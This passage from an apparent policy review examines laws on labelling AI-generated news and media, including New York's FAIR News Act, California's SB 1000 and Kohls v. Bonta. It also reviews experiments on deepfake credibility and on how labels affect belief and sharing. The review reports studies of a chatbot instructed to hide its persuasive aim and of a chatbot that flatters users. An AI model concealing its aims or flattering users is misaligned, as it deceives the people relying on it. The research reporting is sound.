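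There is also a moral premise, which doesn't depend on anyone being misled about facts. People give time and sympathy to words addressed to them because they assume that somebody meant those words. A widower who learns that a chatbot wrote his old friend's letter of condolence may feel cheated, even though the letter contained no errors. On this view, readers have a claim to know whether a person meant what they read.

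Dennett's argument applies most directly to chatbots and fake accounts, which several laws already cover by requiring disclosure in conversations. It also applies to an AI-written column published under an invented name and face, but an unsigned weather report doesn't imitate anyone. Extending the argument to all AI-written news requires assuming that readers believe a particular person wrote each article, which is plausible for an opinion column but much less so for football results.

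### New York's bill on AI-written news

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would require labels on AI-generated news in every medium. Its Senate sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said she wanted to protect public trust in reporting when trust in the media was at an all-time low, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a conspicuous notice on anything "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The notice would appear at the top of the page, image or video, or be spoken at the start of a recording. The bill defines news media to include newsletters, podcasts, sports coverage and entertainment programming. The penalty would be $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000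 for each later one.

The New York bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. Since US copyright protects only human authorship, the exemption should cover an article that a journalist has largely rewritten. Under the EU's exemption, a careful editor's check can replace the label, but in New York checking alone probably wouldn't be enough, because verifying a sentence doesn't make the editor its author. The New York exemption might also cover a realistic composite picture that an artist spent days arranging, however badly it misled people.

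The bill's stated reasons are that AI-generated news contains errors and plagiarism, and that the state has a strong interest in preserving "human news work". Protecting jobs is a different aim from informing readers. A label that put people off AI-written articles would help protect jobs even if the articles were accurate. An earlier draft, the New York State Senate's *S. 8451*, also required a human worker to review AI-generated items before publication, with authority to reject them, and barred employers from using AI to replace staff. The legislature dropped both provisions, so the current bill would require a label but no human review.

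The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, supports the bill. Its president, Jon Schleuss, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and nobody can enforce them (*New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*, 2026). A journalism professor at New York University worried that the word "substantial" was too vague, since an editor couldn't tell whether using AI for research would count. Associations of New York broadcasters and newspaper publishers opposed the bill.

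The FAIR News Act is not yet law. On 4 November it was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, according to NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), and she has until 31 December to sign or veto it. She has signed a law that makes advertisers label synthetic performers. But on 20 November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers may be inaccurate, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Hochul objected that the vetoed bill would have applied to artistic work that isn't meant to be factual. The FAIR News Act is narrower, though its definition of news media includes entertainment.

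### The case for targeting deception

Opponents of labelling by origin argue, as David Rand did about images, that much AI-generated content is accurate and much misleading content involves no AI. They add that the burden of labelling falls on honest users and that people draw false conclusions when labels are missing.

Senator Josh Becker used the last of these arguments for SB 1000, which removed California AI companies' duty to offer a visible label. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) quotes his statement that visible labels risk creating a "binary signal" that unlabelled content is authentic and labelled content is suspect, whether or not either inference is warranted. The bill's findings, which CalMatters reproduces, add that if the label on a picture conflicts with the hidden data in its file, viewers may stop trusting both.

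A missing label is more misleading when fewer publishers comply. If AI wrote 40 of 100 articles and publishers label 30 of those, AI wrote 10 of the 70 unlabelled articles, or one in seven. If publishers label only 10, AI wrote 30 of the 90 unlabelled articles, or one in three. Either way, an unlabelled article is less likely to be AI-generated than one picked at random from all 100, so the missing label is weak evidence that a human wrote it. Readers are wrong to treat it as proof, or to assume that an article is true because a human wrote it. Becker's concern is more serious if the publishers who omit the label are the ones with something to hide, because the least reliable articles are then the most likely to pass as human-written. Experiments have tested whether people draw these inferences.

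Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy group, gave the committee an example of how labels could harm honest users. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may speak through AI voice tools. A label would present their own words as synthetic and might disclose their disability to strangers. Legislators responded by delaying the Act's duties for systems designed mainly as assistive technology and requiring the hidden disclosure to identify such systems from 2029. The same problem would arise with text. Someone with dyslexia who dictates her argument and has a chatbot write it up would get the same label as a website that publishes whatever a model produces.

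SB 1000 supports the premises of this case better than its conclusion. California still requires images, audio and video to be marked by origin, though invisibly, and it has not replaced the visible label with a rule against deception. From January 2027, large platforms will have to tell users about provenance data, so viewers will see a signal again and may read it the way Becker feared. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise liked the bill, objected that visible labels are the "most accessible way" for consumers to learn where content came from. TechNet welcomed their removal, calling them "unfeasible".

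The fuller alternative is a harm label, in Wittenberg and colleagues' terms. Platforms would put it on false articles and fabricated videos, whatever tools were used to make them. This treats text and images alike and targets what most people are worried about. But platforms would have to judge millions of posts quickly. They would also have to decide questions that people disagree about, such as whether an article on immigration is misleading, whereas a publisher knows whether it used a chatbot.

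### Kohls v. Bonta

California tried to regulate deception directly in 2024 with two laws on election deepfakes. AB 2839 banned the distribution of certain "materially deceptive" audio and visual media about candidates, election officials and voting equipment. The definition covered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record", but did not cover text. Satirists could publish such material if they added a disclaimer, and anyone who received deceptive material could sue. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

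Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr Reagan", and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the laws. The Associated Press (2024) reported that Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked AB 2839 in October 2024, saying that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He struck it down in August 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

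Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But AB 2839 restricted speech based on its topic. It also punished only fakes that hurt a candidate, not flattering ones, and it let broadcasters and candidates use fakes with a disclaimer in cases where others could not post them at all. American courts uphold a law of this kind only if it restricts speech as little as possible. Mendez thought California could restrict speech less by relying on defamation, privacy and copyright law, paying for public education, leaving the work to fact-checkers, or limiting the ban to plain falsehoods about matters such as the date and place of voting. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he rejected the disclaimers for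 satire as well.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 on a different ground, federal rules for online platforms, and declined to decide the free-speech question, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Legal Newsline reported that his decision covered only two platforms, X and Rumble.

California has appealed the ruling against AB 2839. The challengers filed their answering brief in March (Alliance Defending Freedom, *Answering Brief of Appellees*, 2026), and in June the Assembly committee still described both laws as blocked. The appeals court doesn't appear to have ruled yet. In September 2026, Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, found that the state's law on AI election deepfakes violated the First Amendment (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

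These rulings are a problem for people who want rules about deception, because AB 2839 was such a rule. It failed partly because the state had to sort true speech from false. The options that Mendez preferred are much narrower rules about deception and would not cover most misleading posts.

The two cases are less informative about a plain duty to say "made with AI". AB 2839 was mainly a ban that some speakers could avoid by adding a disclaimer, though in 2024 Mendez found that the disclaimer requirement unlawfully compelled speech. Judges have been more receptive to some disclosure duties. A district court refused to block a Californian law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data, and the developer xAI has appealed, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. But that law requires disclosure about a company's product rather than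 about an article, as a label would.

### Whether the objection is stronger for text

Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press said in an interview with the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that commercial speech has less protection than editorial speech, so a state may require a label on an advertisement that it couldn't require on a news story. He thinks New York's bill would force newsrooms to adopt "the government's preferred messaging" on AI, a subject of public controversy.

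That distinction applies to both text and images. A state can probably regulate an AI-generated photograph of a lamp, or the description beneath it, more easily than a satirical video or an editorial. Leaving text out did not save AB 2839 and may even have hurt it. According to the synopsis in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the parts of the law that could have stood alone were "underinclusive", meaning they left too much of the problem untouched. A law on election fakes that covers only pictures and recordings is open to a similar objection, because a campaign can print the same lie in a leaflet.

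The objection still seems somewhat stronger for text, for two reasons. First, a realistic fake image falsely suggests that a camera was there, and a label corrects that impression. An unlabelled article implies at most that a person wrote it, so the state would find it harder to show what harm the label prevents. The second and probably more important reason is enforcement. Officials who doubt a publisher's word about its text have to look at how it was written, and New York's bill would let the attorney general issue subpoenas to find out. A newsroom's drafts and chatbot records may contain confidential sources' names. The bill would also let a court, without proof that anyone had been harmed, order a publisher to stop violating the law. Rottman fears officials could use this power against critical coverage.

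Labels spoil text less than they spoil images. A notice across a parody can ruin it, but a news report is still intact with a line above it. The line also wouldn't reveal who the author was, which matters because the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995).

Free speech therefore gives American lawmakers a reason to be careful about labels on news and opinion, but much less reason to exempt AI-written advertising. The First Amendment has no bearing on India's decision to leave text out of its labelling rules.

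### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of text labels can say that rules about deception miss the car-park letters, because no sentence in them is provably false and the council has voted by the time anybody traces the developer. A label on origin also means officials don't have to rule on what is true, which is what got California into trouble. Labelling pictures but not articles makes Becker's binary signal worse, since readers who are used to seeing labels may take an unlabelled article for human work. Villegas Bravo adds that a disclosure leaves evidence, so a person defamed by a fake can prove to a judge that AI made it. She accepts that disclosure doesn't correct false information, and that most people scrolling through a feed won't investigate what they see.

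Critics of these labels would reply, as with the fake kettle reviews, that the deception was about who sent the letters. The council should check that the senders exist, and the law could forbid impersonating residents by any means. A labelling duty might even make things worse, because if a real resident labelled a complaint that a chatbot had drafted for her, the councillor might discount the only genuine letter in the pile.

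The critics also have a partial answer to the moral premise. If readers want to know whether a person takes responsibility for a text, they learn more from a name than from the label "AI-generated", which is the same whether an expert checked every line or nobody read it. This argument is convincing for a flu advisory but less so for a poem or a letter of condolence, where readers also care who wrote the words.

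Both sides would act against an AI account that claims to have watched a bridge fall, because it is a counterfeit person in Dennett's sense and also deceives readers. They disagree about accurate AI-generated content that doesn't pretend to be something else. For the health agency's flu post, supporters of text labels would want a notice on the advisory as well as the picture, perhaps "drafted with AI and checked by our press office". Their opponents would leave an accurate advisory unlabelled and ask only that the caption make clear that the picture doesn't show a local clinic.

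### Four questions of fact

No experiment can settle whether readers are owed the truth about who wrote to them. But much of the rest of the dispute, including with those who defend treating text and images differently, depends on four questions that researchers can investigate.

1. **Do realistic images and recordings mislead people more than text?** Defenders of the difference usually assume so. Their philosophical argument survives if the answer is no, because a fake photograph is still false evidence, but it becomes harder to justify acting on pictures while ignoring articles. People who want rules about deception have the least at stake here, since they would apply the same rules to both.

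2. **What do labels change?** Supporters of text labels need them to help readers judge sources. Their critics expect labels to lower trust in true and false content alike, and to raise belief in whatever has no label. Defenders of the difference need labels to work on images at least, and would be on firmer ground if they worked worse on text.

3. **Why do people who write with AI seldom say so?** If writers stay silent because readers would think less of them, a duty to disclose will punish those who obey it and many others will evade it. If they are silent because nobody asks, or because they think of a chatbot as they think of a spell-checker, a clear rule could change their behaviour at little cost.

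4. **What does undisclosed AI text do to what people believe?** If it does harm even when it is accurate, for example by making one opinion look like many, rules against false statements will not be enough. If the harm comes only from falsehoods, those rules are the better remedy. And if AI text leaves people's beliefs about as accurate as human writing would, defenders of the difference can fairly ask what a label on it is for.

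## Whether images and video mislead people more than text

Defenders of stricter rules for images usually assume that people believe what they see more readily than what they read. Experiments support this for some meanings of "mislead" but not for others. A fake clip of a mayor saying she will close the town library could mislead viewers in three ways. They may believe she said it, think worse of her whether or not they believe it, or fail to notice that AI made the clip.

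### Genuine political clips

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with 7,609 Americans that measured belief and attitudes separately. The experiments used 72 genuine clips, 48 of them political advertisements and 24 of them popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. Each participant was assigned three or four messages, and for each one, software randomly chose whether they watched the clip, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or got nothing. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, the researchers asked people how sure they were that Sanders had really said public college tuition should be free, and whether they agreed with him.

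Compared with the transcript, video raised belief that the event had happened by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. It moved attitudes by only 0.08 and 0.11. If the answers followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.26 would put about 60% of viewers above the average reader and a gap of 0.08 would put about 53% there, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Each of the 72 clips affected belief more than any clip affected attitudes. Reading the transcript instead of nothing moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14, so the words alone changed attitudes about as much as adding pictures and sound did.

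All the clips were real, so the extra belief in video was belief in something true. Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overstated the advantage of video because they compared it with dull transcripts, while a campaign that wanted to persuade readers would write an article. On the other hand, their participants had to look at whatever they were given, but people on a social network may stop for a video and scroll past a paragraph.

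### The same scandal as a video, a recording and a headline

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested a false story instead. They hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren and wrote remarks that Warren might have let slip near a live microphone. In autumn 2020 they recruited 5,724 Americans and showed them a news feed of real stories. Some people's feeds also contained the invented scandal, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024). An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, put the figures at 47%, 48% and 43%, and reported that 30% were deceived by a skit that made clear it used an impersonator.

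The result for attitudes is less clear. In the earlier version, the deepfake lowered feelings towards Warren by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale compared with no scandal, 2.9 points more than the text version did. If the format made no difference, a gap that large would turn up by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The experiment could therefore neither confirm nor rule out a small extra effect of video, though Nieman Lab took the result to mean that viewers thought no worse of Warren than readers did.

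*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found a much clearer gap between video and text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially damaged the target's reputation, but text-only fakes did not.

*Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) reports mixed results from an Irish experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues. An undergraduate with no special training made fakes about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, and 443 people saw, heard or read one of the stories. Of those who read it as text, 6% said they remembered the fake event, compared with 14% for homemade audio or video and 25% for a better fake made with a paid service. The better fake reduced people's willingness to vote for Harris by 23%, and the audio version reduced it by 31%. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on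 voting intentions.

*Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review published in 2025, found only six studies that compared deepfakes with text or with text and photographs. Two found that deepfakes produced no more false memories than text, and two found them no more credible. The other two found them more credible and more vivid.

Differences in content and quality may explain part of this disagreement. In a second experiment, Barari and colleagues asked people to pick out the fakes from a set of news clips. Only 21% recognised a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% recognised one in which Donald Trump resigned. Quality matters too. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 365 Americans a seven-minute lesson about viruses, in some versions with an AI-generated face or voice. The visible and audible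 flaws made the lesson less credible, though people learned about as much from it. They collected these data in 2023, and experiments that used flawed fakes may understate the effect of a fake without such flaws today.

### Spotting fake speeches

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) found that people spot fake speeches more easily on video than in transcripts, which is evidence against the idea that video fools people more easily than text. In its experiments, 2,215 recruited participants judged whether short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden were real or invented. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

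| Format | Actors' voices, 501 recruits | Actors' voices, 41,313 volunteers | Synthetic voices, 1,006 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% (69% with subtitles) | 65% | 62% with subtitles |
| Audio only | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 85–86% | 82–83% | 74% |

Viewers can notice a mouth that moves oddly or a voice that sounds wrong, while readers can only judge whether Trump or Biden would say those words.

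These participants knew that some of the speeches were fake. In a further experiment, Groh and colleagues gave 200 people no such warning and asked what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32% of the fake videos, 13% of the fake audio clips and 7% of the fake transcripts. Fakes were again easiest to spot in video, but people voiced no suspicion about roughly two-thirds of the fake videos.

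The advantage of video depends on flaws that developers are removing. When the researchers compared two kinds of deepfake directly, people recognised 83% of those with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic one. Another experiment suggests what happens when the pictures have no flaws. The researchers laid an actor's voice over genuine footage and asked 206 people whether they were hearing the politician or an actor. Half the voices were actors' in every condition. The genuine pictures made a false voice more believable. People answered "actor" 55% of the time when they only listened, but 45% when they could also see the footage.

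### Current image, video and text models

Experiments with newer video generators have mostly tested whether people can recognise AI footage. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 US adults silent clips of everyday scenes (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Half were real, and the rest came from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly. On average, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but overconfident participants were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

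Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities*, report 60% accuracy with Veo 3 and two other systems. The best generators fool people more often than these averages suggest. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), twenty reviewers judged videos of crisis events and could answer "uncertain". They recognised 60% of the generated clips overall, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0. They also judged 23% of the real clips to be generated, so viewers may often disbelieve real footage of a disaster.

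These scores are much lower than the 86% for fake speeches on video, but the clips in Xue and colleagues' experiment had no sound, and people in the earlier experiments got only 64% right on silent clips. The lower scores therefore don't prove that people have become worse at the task.

People can do little better than guess whether a still image of a face is AI-generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes a large earlier study in which accuracy was at chance and training barely helped. Participants also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones. In another study, participants judged white AI faces to be human more often than real white faces, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

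AI-written text is at least as hard to recognise. Jakesch and colleagues published six experiments in 2023 in which more than 4,600 people tried to tell whether self-descriptions for professional, hospitality and dating profiles were written by AI or by a person. They couldn't do so reliably, according to a summary in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026). The models of that period wrote much worse than today's.

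Joos and colleagues tested newer models on a milder use of AI. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 3, a smaller model, refine six LinkedIn posts written before 2020. The 214 participants were right 49% of the time about whether AI had altered a post. That figure probably slightly understates their ability, because AI had altered three of the four posts each person judged and people tended to assume a human author when unsure. Participants trusted altered posts about as much as the originals, but they trusted posts more when the model had been told to add an idea the writer had never supplied.

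If the need for labels depended only on how well people can detect AI content, AI-written text would need them at least as much as AI video. But mistaking an AI-polished LinkedIn post for unaided work is usually less serious than mistaking a generated video of a flood for real footage. It is more worrying when a model adds ideas to a post than when it polishes the wording, because readers may credit the writer with experience or knowledge that the model made up.

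### Calling a genuine report fake

Fakes can also mislead people by giving politicians an excuse to deny real events, which is what Rini feared most. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for what someone gains by falsely dismissing a true report. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured it in *Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans and real, embarrassing remarks by four former politicians. In two of the experiments, people either watched a clip of the remarks or read a transcript. Some then saw no reply from the politician. Others saw an invented reply that called the report false and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed the politician's opponents.

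Both replies worked against written reports. In those two experiments they raised support for the politician by between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations, and in the first they cut the share of people who opposed the politician from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Across all the experiments that compared a false denial with silence, denials worked in seven of eight tests with written reports but only one of four with video. In that one video test, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

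This is good evidence that people in 2021 and 2022 treated video as harder to deny than text, though the wording of the denials may have exaggerated the difference. A politician caught on video had to claim that somebody had made a deepfake, while one quoted in text only had to say that the story was untrue. Video may also be getting easier to deny as more people learn about deepfakes. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments.

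Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, argue that video no longer offers such protection. In early 2024 they showed 182 people, recruited through German-language channels, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words. Participants were asked to imagine seeing the clip online with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read the politician's response, which was either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Politicians who lied scored 4.4 and 4.1 out of 7 for leadership, compared with about 3.0 for those who apologised. People were also more inclined to think the video was fake after reading the lie.

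However, this experiment shows only that lying worked better than apologizing, which accepts that the video is real. It doesn't show that lying would have worked better than silence, the comparison that Schiff and colleagues made. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the effect came from people's doubts about the video, so the apology itself may have caused much of the damage.

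Viewers sometimes reject genuine footage even when no politician has called it fake. In Barari and colleagues' second experiment, half of the Republicans accepted a real clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, but only 20% of Democrats did, according to WashU.

### What a single survey cannot measure

Most of these experiments showed people an item once and questioned them minutes later. Outside a survey, people may see the same fake several times, from sources that appear independent, and how far it spreads depends on what they notice and share. Groh and colleagues cite research in which videos, especially of an injustice, provoked more anger and engagement than written descriptions of the same events. A video that is no more persuasive than an article could still do far more damage if ten times as many people see it.

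People online also rely on cues that surveys often remove. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes (2026)* examined comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated in Sudan during the war. Of these comments, 37% expressed distrust of the source, while only 10% mentioned the use of AI. Most people rejected the recording because its message clashed with their politics, and they would reject a genuine recording from the other side for the same reason.

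Pictures and words often appear together. Groh and colleagues mention studies in which people were more likely to believe a false claim when it appeared beside a photograph that proved nothing. The generated picture of a crowded clinic in the health agency's flu post could therefore make the advisory more believable, whether or not its advice was right. An experiment that compares a video with a transcript can't detect this effect.

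PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that, in a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, deepfakes harmed reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake. One of the videos made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters at the US Capitol.

### The effect on the case for different rules

These results support defenders of stricter labelling for images who argue that recordings serve as evidence. People treat video as better proof that something happened, at least when the video is genuine, and lies about it have been harder to sustain. Lawmakers therefore have a reason to protect that trust from unlabelled fakes.

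The results give much weaker support to the view that AI-written articles don't need labels because only pictures fool people. More than four in ten people who only read the false story about Warren believed it. That story was written without AI, though, so a rule on AI-generated text wouldn't have covered it.

| Outcome | Video, audio and images | Text | Effect on the case for stricter rules on images |
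|---|---|---|---|
| Believing that an event happened | More belief than text for genuine clips; mixed results for deepfakes | As much belief as a deepfake in the Warren experiment | Supports it moderately |
| Changing an attitude | Slightly more change than text for genuine clips; anything from no clear advantage to a large one for fakes | Also changes attitudes, though some text-only fakes did no damage | Supports it weakly |
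| Recognising a fake speech | 74–86% correct for video with sound | 43–58% correct for transcripts | Counts against it, though better fakes may remove the difference |
| Recognising AI-made content | About 60% correct for recent video; near chance for faces | Near chance | Gives no reason to label images alone |
| Falsely denying a genuine report | Beat silence in one of four tests | Beat silence in seven of eight tests | Supports protecting recordings from doubt |

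## What labels change in belief, persuasion and sharing

People treat recordings as evidence, so a label on a fake one should lower their belief in it. When *Labeling AI-Generated Content* (2023) appeared, there was little direct evidence that labels on AI-generated media worked. Researchers have since tested labels on policy arguments, headlines, chatbots, pictures and videos. Labels often make people rate content as less accurate, but a plain "AI-generated" label has not made arguments noticeably less persuasive. Its effects on sharing are mixed.

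### Written arguments

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read a message of about 100 words. The message argued for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes a salary or making social media platforms liable for harmful posts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. One group was told that the message came from an "expert AI model", another that it came from a human policy expert, and a third was told nothing about the author. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

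Support rose by an average of 9.74 points overall, 9.44 with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. After adjusting for the topic and for people's earlier views, Gallegos and colleagues put the difference between the AI label and no label at 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from -1.73 to 1.96. The AI label may therefore have reduced the message's effect by up to about 1.7 points, or a little under a fifth, but a much larger reduction is unlikely.

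Nearly 95% of participants who saw the label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. In the group with no label, only 31% thought that AI had written the message, so the label was new information for most of those who saw it.

However, the label's wording may have made the message more persuasive. It called the chatbot an expert, which no law requires publishers to do, and this could have offset some of the distrust that a plain label would cause. There was also weak evidence of a penalty among older participants, who moved about three points less when they thought the author was an AI model than when they thought it was a human expert.

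In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) used a plainer label and a better sample. In mid-2024 they surveyed 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited through randomly selected postal addresses. Participants read what looked like a BBC news page about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For about half of them, the page ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

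The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, or about 3%. Support for basic income and general concern about online misinformation did not change measurably.

Some of the accuracy penalty may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. More than half of the people Wang and colleagues asked had heard little or nothing about it. The penalty was 0.16 points smaller among participants who read a short, neutral explanation of the technology before the article than among the rest. It may therefore have shrunk as more people have used chatbots.

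In the American experiment, by contrast, the AI label hardly affected rated accuracy. The average rating was 63.5 out of 100 with the label and 63.9 without it, results that are hard to reconcile with a true drop of four points. The word "expert" may explain why the two experiments had different results, though they also differed in country, topic and layout.

### Headlines and short posts

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its rated accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it.

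Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done the whole job without human help, not that the content was false. The label would therefore lower belief in a true headline that a newspaper shortened with a chatbot about as much as in a story that a website had a chatbot invent. Lower belief makes readers more accurate about false headlines but less accurate about true ones, so the label doesn't help them tell the two apart.

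Not every study finds a penalty. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Li and Yang in which labels on accurate and inaccurate articles had no significant effect on accuracy ratings, credibility or willingness to share. The news site The Debrief reports a result from the *Journal of Science Communication* in which AI labels on social media posts about science made misinformation more credible and correct information less credible. If other researchers confirm that result, labels on such posts would do more harm than good.

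### Chatbots that argue a case

People who talk to a chatbot usually know that it is AI, whereas readers may not know that AI wrote an article. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling chatbot users that it is AI makes any difference. In the last week of July 2026, just before the EU's notice rules took effect, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would defend, its method of persuasion and a directive to hide its aim.

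Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, but by only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat a difference under 3.7 points as negligible, and the AI label's effect was well within that limit.

The label failed because participants already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions, however, gave people new information. It isn't clear which part of the instructions mattered most, and the order to hide the aim may have annoyed people more than the aim itself. A real campaign would also have to describe its instructions honestly.

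A related experiment with 2,610 people, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), used a chatbot that tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. A basic AI notice did not change their opinions of the chatbot. Explicit warnings about its flattery made people trust it slightly less and see it as less objective, but had little effect on whether its advice swayed them.

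These results suggest that interaction notices offer little protection when users already know they are talking to a machine. They are less relevant to an article or a post in a feed, where the label may be the first sign that AI was used.

### Labels on pictures

In October and December 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues tested process labels and harm labels on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said whether they would share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's central claim.

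Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The larger drop is about equal to how much more people believed genuine video clips than transcripts. In the second experiment, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The plain AI label had almost no effect on sharing. It lowered people's stated willingness to share by 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The first experiment's other labels, which called the content artificial, manipulated or false, did reduce willingness to share. A platform that wants fewer people to share fakes therefore has some reason to prefer a harm label.

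Harm labels did no better than AI labels in Germany. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had really happened. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the AI images by 0.27 standard deviations, and a "Misleading" label lowered it by 0.28. However, small print under the "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the media, so the experiment can show only that adding a warning to that information made no difference.

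*It Works When It Works*, a paper about political images, reports two experiments in which labels convinced people that a picture involved less human work, even when the label was wrong, but didn't change how true they thought the picture was or how willing they were to engage with it. The evidence that labels reduce belief is still better than the evidence that they don't, but the effect is small and may depend on the pictures.

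The effect could also be smaller outside a survey. Some of the American participants said they had missed the label at first, even though they were looking at a single post rather than scrolling through hundreds.

### Videos that viewers know are fake

People can know from a label that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people what looked like secret footage of an invented local official, John Carter, admitting he had taken a bribe. Some saw a genuine recording of an actor, others saw a deepfake with the same script, and a control group saw the recording with slot machine noise covering the confession.

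Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty, from -3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". In the second of three experiments, the control group averaged -0.29. These are the averages for the other groups.

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Genuine recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| Deepfake videos exist | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 1.29 |

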